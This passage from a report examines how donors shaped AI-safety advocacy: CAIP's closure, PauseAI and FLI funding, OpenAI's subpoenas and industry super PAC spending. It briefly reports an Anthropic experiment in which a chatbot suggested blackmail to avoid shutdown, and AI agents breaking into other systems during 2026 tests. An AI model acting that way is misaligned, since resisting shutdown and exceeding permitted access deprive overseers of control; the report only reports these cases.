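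The scores also depend on how costs are counted. Abramovitch subtracted a channel's earnings from its costs, so *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast that cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, had a net cost of $250,000. If sponsors had paid it another $200,000, its net cost would have fallen to $50,000 and its score would have risen fivefold, even with no change in viewing time. Subtracting earnings makes some sense for a donor who only has to cover the shortfall, but a podcast that can nearly support itself may not need the donor.

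One reader applied the method to *Writing Doom*, treating the $20,000 prize as the film's entire cost, and got 228 minutes per dollar before any weighting. Shepherd made the film before she won, so the real cost could be much higher. Counting only the prize can make contests look very cheap, because the losing entrants pay for their own work.

### Do the videos change anyone's mind?

Percy, another reader of the study, argued that it measured the cost of views, not effectiveness, because YouTube offers no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or acted differently. Minutes watched show that people chose to keep watching, but a viewer can enjoy a video about extinction and still oppose a ban, or may have supported one before watching.

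Trying to increase viewing time can also change a video's message. Drew Spartz, whose channel *Species* did very well in the study, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. The new title had a basis in the research, but it may have given viewers a different idea of what the experiment showed.

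The people who make these videos are also very unsure how much watching them is worth. One assessment of AI in Context gave a rough guess that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. That hundredfold range is probably wider than the gap between the best and worst channels under any reasonable set of weights.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people one of these videos and then measured their support for a pause or a ban. The nearest evidence is about what people already think. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. That leaves plenty of room to change minds, but it could also mean that warnings about extinction persuade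 fewer people than warnings about work.

Researchers could test whether such videos change opinions by randomly assigning 1,000 people to watch a ten-minute video about superintelligence and another 1,000 to watch something unrelated, then asking everyone a month later whether they supported a ban. If about half of the second group supported one, a study of this size would have a good chance of detecting a difference of six or seven percentage points. At an assumed $5 per participant, the study would cost $10,000, a tenth of what FLI planned to spend on creators every month.

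## Did funding decide which calls for restraint were heard?

Donors decided which campaigns could pay their staff. The record up to October 2026 suggests that money had a large effect on which organisations lasted and how widely they could publicise their views, but a small effect on whether anybody called for a pause. It does not establish that donors also decided which calls for restraint reached lawmakers, journalists and voters. That would be true only if those audiences would have heard noticeably different demands had donors divided the same money differently.

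Donors can influence a message in five ways. They keep some groups open and let others close. They use calls for proposals to tell applicants what to ask for. They favour certain legal forms, which restrict what a group may do with the money. Their grantees may hold back opinions that could lose them the next grant. Donors can also pay to spread a message, for instance through advertising. The evidence is uneven because closures and advertising budgets leave a public record, while withheld opinions leave almost none.

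The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is the best single test case because it campaigned for strong federal law, explained why it did not ask for a pause, and then closed for lack of money.

### CAIP's two years in Washington

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Most left soon after CAIP hired its first professionals that winter. Jason Green-Lowe had joined to work on legislation, but he ended up running the organisation as well, and wrote its grant applications until October 2024. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and reached ten only in January 2025.

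Its main product was a model law, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Developers of the most advanced models would need a private audit, and a small government office could block a release if the audit looked inadequate. Sellers would report large sales of AI chips. Groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

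By May 2025 CAIP had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and appeared in 46 news stories. Green-Lowe wrote that his team met most of the people responsible for AI policy in Congress about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in just under two years is only about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 voting members, so his description can't hold for the whole period unless few offices had someone responsible for AI policy.

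CAIP's results are hard to check. It says three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, but it won't name the offices because that would break Washington's norms of confidentiality. None of those bills passed, but that Congress passed unusually few. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA suppliers to check their customers. A former staff member wrote that nobody really knows how much difference CAIP made.

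The organisation needed at least $1.6 million a year, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. In 2024, that money had seemed easy to raise. Several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that it took about 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise the money for their salary.

Most of those donors remain anonymous. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $288,000 for CAIP in 2024, about two months of spending at its 2025 rate. CAIP and the Center for AI Safety both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023, and *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* linked both to money from Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, so the Lightspeed money may have gone to CAIP.

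In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Eight funders turned it down: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. MIRI wanted a far stronger policy than CAIP did, so at least one of the eight did not find restraint too radical. Alexander had been a recommender in the SFF round that supported CAIP the year before.

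With about $150,000 in cash, CAIP could operate only until the end of May. FLI would not announce its grants until June, and SFF would probably not pay until September or October. Another donor had promised money for a charity that CAIP was setting up, but the tax authorities had not yet approved the charity. CAIP would have needed roughly $530,000 to $670,000 to stay open until SFF's likely payment date, with no guarantee of a grant, so it closed.

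### Was it CAIP or the funders?

People who knew the funding landscape told the former staff member that CAIP's own failings were the main reason. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lacked technical expertise. The staff then disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. He had at first blamed funders' opposition to advocacy, but these conversations persuaded him that CAIP's mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. Nobody he spoke to believed that CAIP had done harm overall.

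One of the departing founders, Thomas Larsen, left in the spring of 2024. CAIP's director said Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and doubted that CAIP could succeed before somebody built superintelligence. A reader guessed that donors had trusted Larsen personally and lost interest when he left, and the director largely agreed. But SFF recommended its $288,000 in the second half of 2024, after Larsen had left, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. Other donors may have taken longer to notice his departure.

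The funders' own explanations were brief:

| Funder | Decision | Reason it gave CAIP |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Rejected in March 2024 | None, in a standard letter |
| Open Philanthropy | Declined in 2025 | Doubts about its political skill, and an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups |
| Longview Philanthropy | Declined in 2025 | More promising AI policy projects than its donors could fund |
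| Macroscopic | Declined in 2025 | None, beyond having consulted advisers |

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who had worked at CAIP until February 2024 told CAIP's director that political advocacy in general seemed unpromising. Another manager at the fund said he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view, and an SFF recommender admitted to relying mainly on what people in Washington had said. If several funders consulted the same few people, those people's poor opinion of CAIP could have cost it several grants.

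The former staff member also thought funders set the bar for all advocacy too high. He had heard two reasons for the high bar. The first was that weak groups take up officials' limited time, which better groups might have used. He doubted this, citing Representative Bill Foster, who attended a CAIP event where students demonstrated AI risks and who later attended other groups' events on AI safety. The second was that bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lead to a flawed law. He found this more persuasive, but pointed out that AI would become a political issue whether or not safety groups took part.

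Both explanations are partly right, but CAIP's closure is weak evidence that money for advocates had run out. That year SFF recommended $3.4 million for four other advocacy groups, more than twice CAIP's annual budget. The groups were the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and Encode. Funders' high bar explains why CAIP had so few potential funders, and CAIP's own record probably explains why other groups did better with those that remained.

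### Did donors have only pause groups and modest work left to choose from?

The former staff member argued that donors who expected dangerous AI within five years had little to fund between radical groups such as PauseAI and work unlikely to matter in time. If he was right, the loss of one organisation removed a whole kind of demand from public debate, which would be good evidence that funding decided which demands people heard.

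The groups that did win money make this look too stark:

| Group | Known funders | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Open Philanthropy | Present harms and catastrophic risks, with the largest team in the field |
| Encode | FLI, SFF | Federal and state bills, including SB 1047 |
| Secure AI Project | SFF | State safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
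| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | SFF | National security, especially control of AI chips |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both became law after CAIP closed. They go further than the voluntary standards that CAIP criticised because they place legal duties on the largest developers. The former staff member evidently valued them, since he planned to give some of his own money to the Secure AI Project.

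His claim holds for a smaller niche. He knew of no other advocacy organisation drafting a federal system that would let officials stop the release of a dangerous model. CAIP had concentrated on Congress because state laws are a poor substitute if Congress can override them. Its closure removed this proposal and the people who knew how to explain it to congressional staff, but not the demand for a pause, which CAIP had never made.

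The more radical groups survived. PauseAI US planned to spend about $300,000 in 2025, less than a fifth of CAIP's budget, and PauseAI relied heavily on volunteers. A volunteer movement can hold a protest even when it is very small, but Green-Lowe thought that covering Congress took at least two lobbyists, supported by policy and communications staff. A shortage of money therefore favours groups that make broad demands in public over groups that negotiate the details of a bill.

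PauseAI came close to the same end. It expected to run out of money in October 2026. A reader of its appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked what would happen to the local chapters, which mostly support themselves but rely on the central organisation for coordination. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since listed $1,497,000 for PauseAI in its 2026 round, about five times what PauseAI said it needed to survive for a year, and another $38,000 for PauseAI's German branch.

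Of the larger sum, $1,017,000 is from Jaan Tallinn and $480,000 is from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined the 2026 round as a second funder. Open Philanthropy had never openly used Moskovitz's money to back a pause campaign. These are recommendations, so the final payments could differ. Still, two donors could keep the central organisation of an international movement open, or could have let it close by declining to fund it.

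### What donors asked for and what the law let them buy

Calls for proposals probably influenced the choice between research and advocacy more than the choice between a pause and regulation. The Long-Term Future Fund published sample portfolios of 20 imaginary grants to show applicants what it might support. Most involved research or further academic study. The closest to advocacy was a grant for a communications firm to train people at other organisations in good practice. Someone deciding what to found would reasonably conclude that a research project was more likely to be funded.

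Training programmes also steered people towards research. The former CAIP staff member counted more than ten fellowships for AI safety research and none that prepared people to go straight into advocacy. He thought Open Philanthropy seemed open to proposals for an advocacy fellowship. By then the shortage of trained advocates had become a reason for funders to be cautious, since a fund that wants applicants with experienced political staff will find few.

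FLI's 2025 call for public engagement invited organising, and FLI was willing to fund two campaigns against superintelligence. Yet its $200,000 grant to PauseAI US was for work on "responsible AI development", a phrase almost any AI company could endorse. FLI's wording affected how the project appeared on paper but apparently not what PauseAI US said in public, where it continued to demand a treaty.

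Tax law often makes the more ambitious demand easier to fund. An ordinary charity can call for a treaty that nobody is negotiating yet, but a group that spends most of its time asking Congress to pass a particular audit law usually needs to be a 501(c)(4), which many institutional donors won't fund. This directly hurt CAIP. When Open Philanthropy declined to fund it, the funder suggested that a standard nonprofit could do much of CAIP's work.

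CAIP had also heard that SFF would place limits on grants to 501(c)(4) groups. SFF's 2026 list includes none of the four advocacy groups that it supported with $3.4 million in 2025. Such limits could explain why the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is missing, but not why the AI Policy Institute is, since it has received its SFF money through a charity. Some of the four may not have applied. SFF did recommend money for PauseAI in 2026, so donors do not always prefer the milder demand.

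### What applicants left unsaid

The most troubling possibility is that groups wanted a pause but kept quiet to please their funders. Leahy and Gabe describe many people who thought a halt would be good but impossible, and who asked for something milder to be taken seriously. These people avoided outright lies but chose their words tactically.

They had spoken to investors, business contacts and politicians as well as members of the AI safety community. Most investors and politicians don't depend on AI safety grants, so fear of losing one can't be the general explanation. The people they spoke to were worried about the Overton window, the range of proposals that people treat as reasonable at a given time. Another common worry is that officials who have refused a request for a pause will be less willing to consider a smaller request from the same person.

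CAIP gave a similar reason for its choice. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better than audits if governments could agree on one and enforce it. But when his team raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended. Talking about mandatory audits got them invited back. So they left a pause out of their bill but included measures that could support a future one, such as records of who owned large numbers of chips.

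He wrote this in a fundraising appeal, so he may also have wanted to reassure donors who disliked talk of a pause. But his account is plausible, and at least one funder seems to have wanted blunter language from CAIP. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him in 2025 that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. The manager feared that CAIP would trade honesty for political influence. A group trying to please that manager would have talked more about extinction, as ControlAI does.

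There is better evidence that applicants are polite about the funders themselves. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that it had been "somewhat unlucky" with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews. CAIP's director read this as a very polite way of saying that Apart couldn't find out why it wasn't getting more money. He published his own long criticism only when CAIP was almost out of money, and even then he didn't name most individual grantmakers and showed the main funders drafts in advance.

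Staying silent about a funder's procedures is different from staying silent about a pause. Showing that money stopped groups from calling for a pause would require finding groups that dropped the demand around the time they applied for a grant, or staff who admitted leaving it out because of funding. Neither CAIP's account nor Leahy and Gabe's contains such a case.

### How much reach the money bought

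Funding had its clearest effect on the message through paid advertising and sponsorship. FLI's $8 million advertising campaign in 2026 asked for regulation, and no known payment for a message demanding a halt came close to that amount. A voter who saw only the advertisements would have heard much more about children and jobs than about a treaty. ControlAI also reached far larger audiences by sponsoring established YouTube channels than it did on its own.

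Attention is scarcer in Congress than on YouTube. CAIP's director guessed that a typical staff member had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI policy. Many of the staff his team met had never heard anyone argue that AI could cause a catastrophe. A group that can afford to keep sending people to their offices has a good chance of determining what they hear about the subject.

Industry could afford much more lobbying than any advocate. According to Green-Lowe, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, 15 times CAIP's yearly budget. CAIP and the Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023. Both groups were tiny by Washington's standards, though critics quoted at the time described their work as a well-funded smokescreen.

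A campaign against strict rules for advanced AI had gathered strength by 2024. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose alliance led by IBM and Meta that included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. It also reports that Representative Ted Lieu called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, but a year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

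The lobbyists may not have caused Lieu's change of mind, because his question was a fair one that he could have reached without them. If money mattered, the imbalance between advocates and industry probably mattered more than how philanthropists divided their grants. Moving all of CAIP's $1.6 million to PauseAI US, or all of PauseAI US's money to CAIP, would not have narrowed the gap between their combined budget and Meta's.

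### Did attention come before the money?

Attention to calls for restraint mostly rose before donors began to fund them, which suggests that grants did not create the demand.

| Period | Attention | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | FLI's pause letter and warnings from prominent AI figures alarm Congress | FLI has Vitalik Buterin's gift, but the new pause groups have little or nothing |
| Second half of 2023 | The AI Policy Institute opens in August and soon meets two dozen lawmakers | Three pause projects receive $138,900 from Lightspeed |
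| 2024 | Lieu asks for evidence of a specific threat | SFF spends more on advocacy, but almost none of it on a pause or prohibition |
| 2025 | FLI publishes its call to prohibit superintelligence | FLI funds both PauseAI groups, SFF supports MIRI, and CAIP closes |
| 2026 | AI agents cause security incidents, and AI company employees call for slower development | FLI spends $8 million on advertisements, and SFF recommends $1.5 million for PauseAI |

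FLI is the main exception, because it was already rich when it published the letter that began much of this campaigning. Its money paid for the staff who organised the letter, but an open letter costs little, and FLI had published others when it was much smaller. The famous signatures and the recent release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably did more to get the letter heard than FLI's wealth did.

Green-Lowe regards the spring of 2023 as a wasted opportunity. Congress was frightened by what it heard from people such as the researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but AI safety groups had neither a bill to offer nor lobbyists to promote one. On this account, Congress was already paying attention, but the lack of earlier funding limited what anyone could do with that attention.

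Polls follow the same pattern. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in late 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in August 2023, when Holly Elmore had just begun asking for money for her moratorium campaign. It was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025, even though FLI's marketing budget grew six-fold between 2023 and 2025.

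The later spending can't have caused a jump in concern that happened before it. It may still have had an effect, since concern might have fallen without it, and Pew's 2025 survey came before FLI's big advertising campaign.

Pollsters have changed their questions about a pause or ban too often to show a reliable trend. In spring 2023 Rethink Priorities, Elmore's former employer, estimated that 51 per cent of American adults would support a pause on some AI research and 25 per cent would oppose it. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, found in 2023 that 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In October 2025 FLI reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. The last two figures are almost the same, so they give no sign of a large rise in support while funding grew.

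Some of the polling also came from campaigners. The AI Policy Institute reported in August 2023 that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. SFF's grants to the institute came later. Its recent polls are not fully independent evidence of public demand, because they depend partly on money from Tallinn, who signed the pause letter.

Polls are also weak evidence of which organisation people would listen to. Someone can support a pause and still dislike PauseAI's protests, or object to every detailed plan for a treaty. Critics of the movement compare it with the campaign against nuclear weapons, which had wide support in principle but could not agree on a proposal that governments would adopt.

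Press attention may have reduced funding. A government relations professional who read CAIP's appeal pointed out that journalists had tied advocacy groups to their rich donors, which made it riskier for a well-known person to support federal policy work. The professional didn't know whether this had affected CAIP. This explanation would fit Moskovitz's worries about his reputation, but not Tallinn's decision to keep giving after the same coverage named him.

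### Causes outside the grants

New AI models are the simplest explanation, other than advocacy funding, for the rise in concern. Companies spent billions of dollars building and promoting them, and hundreds of millions of people tried them, which is more exposure to AI than any advocacy group could have paid for.

Warnings from scientists helped calls for restraint get heard, but they were not entirely independent of funding. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Altman both signed it. Grants helped to pay the organisers, but not the signatories whose names made the statement news. It asked for no particular policy, so it helped both advocates of regulation and advocates of a pause.

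In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Incidents like these give lawmakers the kind of specific harm Lieu had asked about two years earlier. CAIP had expected that Congress would probably act only after a "warning shot", and saw its job as having a bill and trusted contacts ready when one came. Its model law was still available, but the team that had spent two years explaining it to congressional staff was gone. The incidents would have produced calls for restraint anyway. The strongest argument that funding mattered is that donors had helped decide who would be in Washington with a detailed proposal.

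In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter calling for slower development. The grants that funded PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI did not pay the signatories, and their employers had a commercial reason to want faster development. The letter shows that a call for restraint could come from inside the industry without a paid campaign.

Philanthropy may still have played an indirect part. Open Philanthropy spent years paying for courses and fellowships that prepared people to work on AI safety, and some of those people took jobs at AI companies. If any of them signed, its money helped produce a call for slower development, even though it had preferred to fund training rather than advocacy.

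## Are critics right that a few rich donors speak through these groups?

FLI has funded Encode, PauseAI and PauseAI US, and so have grant programmes that depend heavily on Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board. A legislator who hears from all four organisations is therefore hearing from groups with closely linked funding. Critics think this is true of the whole field, with a few people who made fortunes in technology paying for the organisers, the advertisements and some of the polls, and lawmakers mistaking the result for a public movement. Some of these donors hold shares in AI companies, which makes it harder to tell whose interests the campaigns serve.

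### Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy

The charge became widely known in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators most involved in the majority leader's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

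Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and, in spring 2023, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation for work on AI and biosecurity. A RAND researcher circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND explained that the document was not final.

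Politico also found close ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in the company in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on its board. Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. However, Open Philanthropy had said in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity".

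This is good evidence that one donor paid for much of the AI expertise available to Congress, which had little of its own. It is weaker evidence that the donor decided what the experts recommended, because the critics Politico quoted mostly described what such an arrangement could lead to. Their main fear was that a focus on distant catastrophes would distract Congress from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. That objection could apply equally to a campaign for a pause. They also feared that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors, but this argument doesn't apply to a pause, which would stop both companies from training their next models.

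### Where critics merge the funders

By 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump, was blaming public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Fortune (2025). He named Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as its backers. He drew his evidence from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping the think tanks, nonprofits and futurists that warn about AI.

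In a post copied on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that two earlier summaries of effective altruist money for existential risk from AI, $500 million and $883 million, had left out FLI's $665 million. Adding it brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. But the $665 million is roughly the paper value of Vitalik Buterin's coins, which was more than FLI could sell them for. FLI spent about $80 million in total from 2023 to 2025, including grants.

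The maps include very different kinds of groups. The fellows and think tanks in Politico's article were not campaigning for a pause, and there is no public record of Open Philanthropy funding PauseAI, PauseAI US or ControlAI in 2023–2025. Holly Elmore has complained that it refused to help her. Open Philanthropy did fund MIRI generously, but as a research institute. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, before the first pause letter, although his foundation had by then paid for some videos explaining AI risk.

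Sacks's accusation has since become a little more accurate. SFF's 2026 round included $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI, so his money now supports a pause campaign. The public record showed no such support when Sacks made the accusation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas in a lawsuit to try to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk had sued to stop the company's conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure, and OpenAI suspected that he was behind some of the nonprofits that also opposed the conversion. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits: the Midas Project, Encode, FLI, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Of these, only FLI was a major campaigner for a pause or prohibition.

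The Midas Project monitors AI companies, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee. OpenAI demanded the names of all the group's funders, the dates and amounts of their gifts, and documents about OpenAI's structure. OpenAI also asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, the California safety law Encode had worked on, a request that is hard to explain as a search for Musk's money.

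The groups were mostly willing to answer the narrower question about Musk. Johnston said he wouldn't have minded being asked about him, and noted that his group's tax filing showed less than $75,000 in income the year before. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode. The San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI that it had no relationship with him. FLI called the demands "quite broad". It was the only recipient for which the question had an obvious basis, because Musk had paid for its first research grants.

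OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. He said the other groups seemed to oppose it too and could in theory have Musk's backing. One of OpenAI's lawyers said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

Little seems to have come of the search. *OpenAI #15*, by Mowshowitz, reproduced Calvin's account that Encode objected to the subpoena and OpenAI never replied. Johnston also avoided handing over everything. A judge said the court was reconsidering how much OpenAI could ask for after seeing the scope of its demands. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and any role Meta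 had played in it. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October and had won the trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026). There appears to be no public evidence that Musk paid for the groups' criticism, and no report of a court enforcing the subpoenas.

They were still costly for small organisations. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Every insurer Johnston approached refused to cover the Midas Project against legal costs, and at least one said the dispute was the reason.

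### What the groups disclose

The campaigns could answer much of the critics' charge by publishing a list of their donors, and some have nearly done so. The table includes the main political committees, described below, on both sides of the fight over AI rules.

| Group | Names its donors? | Gives amounts? | Official filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Yes, on its website | Yes | Dutch foundation's annual report |
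| PauseAI US | Some | Some, mostly through its funders' records | US charity tax return, without donors' names |
| FLI | Its main ones | Yes for its income, but not for many grants it makes | Audited accounts and US charity tax return |
| MIRI | Some, but its largest donor of 2021 is anonymous | For its largest gifts | US charity tax return, without donors' names |
| ControlAI | Not in its public appeal | One gift, in Germany's lobbying register | British company accounts and a US tax return, without donors' names |
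| Leading the Future | Yes | Yes | Reports to the Federal Election Commission |
| Build American AI, its nonprofit arm | No | No | Nonprofit tax return and broadcasters' records of its advertisements |
| Public First's super PACs | Yes | Yes | Reports to the Federal Election Commission |
| Public First Action, their nonprofit partner | Anthropic has announced its own gifts | For Anthropic's gifts | Nonprofit tax return, without donors' names |

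PauseAI discloses more than the law requires. ControlAI discloses less than the industry's own super PAC, which must name its donors under election law. Critics are right to want more disclosure from ControlAI, even though its supporters can reasonably say that donors deserve privacy when a large company is subpoenaing its opponents. ControlAI asks lawmakers to restrict an entire industry, and those lawmakers can't check whether its donors have a stake in the outcome.

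Some of the groups also reply that they have volunteers and small donors. This is partly true of PauseAI, though its three largest donors gave about 84 per cent of the money on its list. Its accounts leave out the unpaid work of people who march and run local chapters, which makes up most of the movement's activity. FLI received almost nothing from small donors in 2025, and ControlAI doesn't accept small gifts. ControlAI's supporters write to lawmakers for free, but it recruits many of them through paid advertising.

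### How does this compare with the industry's political spending?

The largest political fund in the debate, Leading the Future, is on the other side. It launched in August 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026), it had raised $125.79 million by 29 October 2026. That is about 2.7 times everything FLI spent in 2025.

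Very few people gave most of Leading the Future's money. Truthdig lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Those gifts would make up 99 per cent of the total. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) puts the two investors and their firm at a combined $50 million, which would lower the share to 60 per cent. PauseAI's three largest donors supplied about 84 per cent of the money on its list, so Leading the Future relies more heavily than PauseAI on its biggest donors if Truthdig is right, and less heavily if Reuters is.

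Some of Leading the Future's spending is also hard to follow. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Build American AI spent over $5 million on television advertisements praising data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas, including one with the line that the future "won't be built by politicians or special interests".

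The main opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. It spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterm elections by its own count, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First's nonprofit partner had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but a large gift for other work can free a group's remaining money for campaigning.

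A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, also formed to counter Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million opposing two candidates who both lost, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

AI safety groups are no longer tiny compared with the industry in American election spending. In the most expensive contest, a June primary in New York, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of regulation.

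The picture still fits restraint advocacy. Public First asks for regulation, and a pause would stop the company that supplies much of its money from training larger models, so counting its $63 million as money for a pause would repeat the mistake in the funding maps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) places both networks on the industry's side, and counts more than $180 million going from AI companies, their executives and their investors to political groups before the midterms. The charge that a few rich donors speak through an organisation applies to these networks as well as to PauseAI.

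Both sides expect to continue. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election according to Stan, or $30 million according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). Public First plans to make AI an issue in races at every level in 2028. Some donors are less keen, and the Brockmans reportedly withdrew a pledge of another $25 million to Leading the Future.

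But being outspent doesn't make a group independent, because a foundation that pays most of a campaign's bills could pressure it however much the industry spends. The spending gap is better evidence against Sacks's claim that donors manufactured public distrust. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's 2026 exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Pause groups had far too little money to produce those results, and data centres were never their main subject. The ballot results don't show support for a ban on superintelligence, though, since someone can oppose a data centre over noise or electricity bills.

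### Can a message depend on donors and still be true?

A message depends on its donors if it would change or disappear without them. CAIP's model law largely depended on donors in this sense, because the people promoting it in Congress lost their jobs when the money ran out. But CAIP's closure had no bearing on whether audits would prevent a catastrophe.

Funding still matters when listeners have to take a claim on trust. A senator can read a bill but can't check an estimate of the chance of human extinction, so it makes sense to ask who pays the person offering it and what the payer stands to gain. Tallinn gives less cause for suspicion here than most donors, since a pause would probably reduce the value of his Anthropic shares. That suggests he is sincere, though he could still be wrong about superintelligence. Leading the Future's investors would profit from the policies it promotes, which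 is a reason to check its claims more carefully, but some of those claims may be right.

The claim that donors speak through these groups also suggests that donors decide what the groups say. Elmore and Joep Meindertsma were calling for a pause before either had a large funder, and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about superintelligence for years before MIRI received its biggest gifts. Buterin's money pays for campaigns he publicly opposes. Donors seem to have had most of their influence by choosing which people who already held these views could afford to keep promoting them.

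That still gives a few people a lot of influence, and officials should take it into account when they count support. If FLI funds three groups and all three endorse its declaration, the four endorsements are weaker evidence of public opinion than four independent ones would be. An independent poll or a letter from a constituent no campaign had contacted would be better evidence of what voters want.
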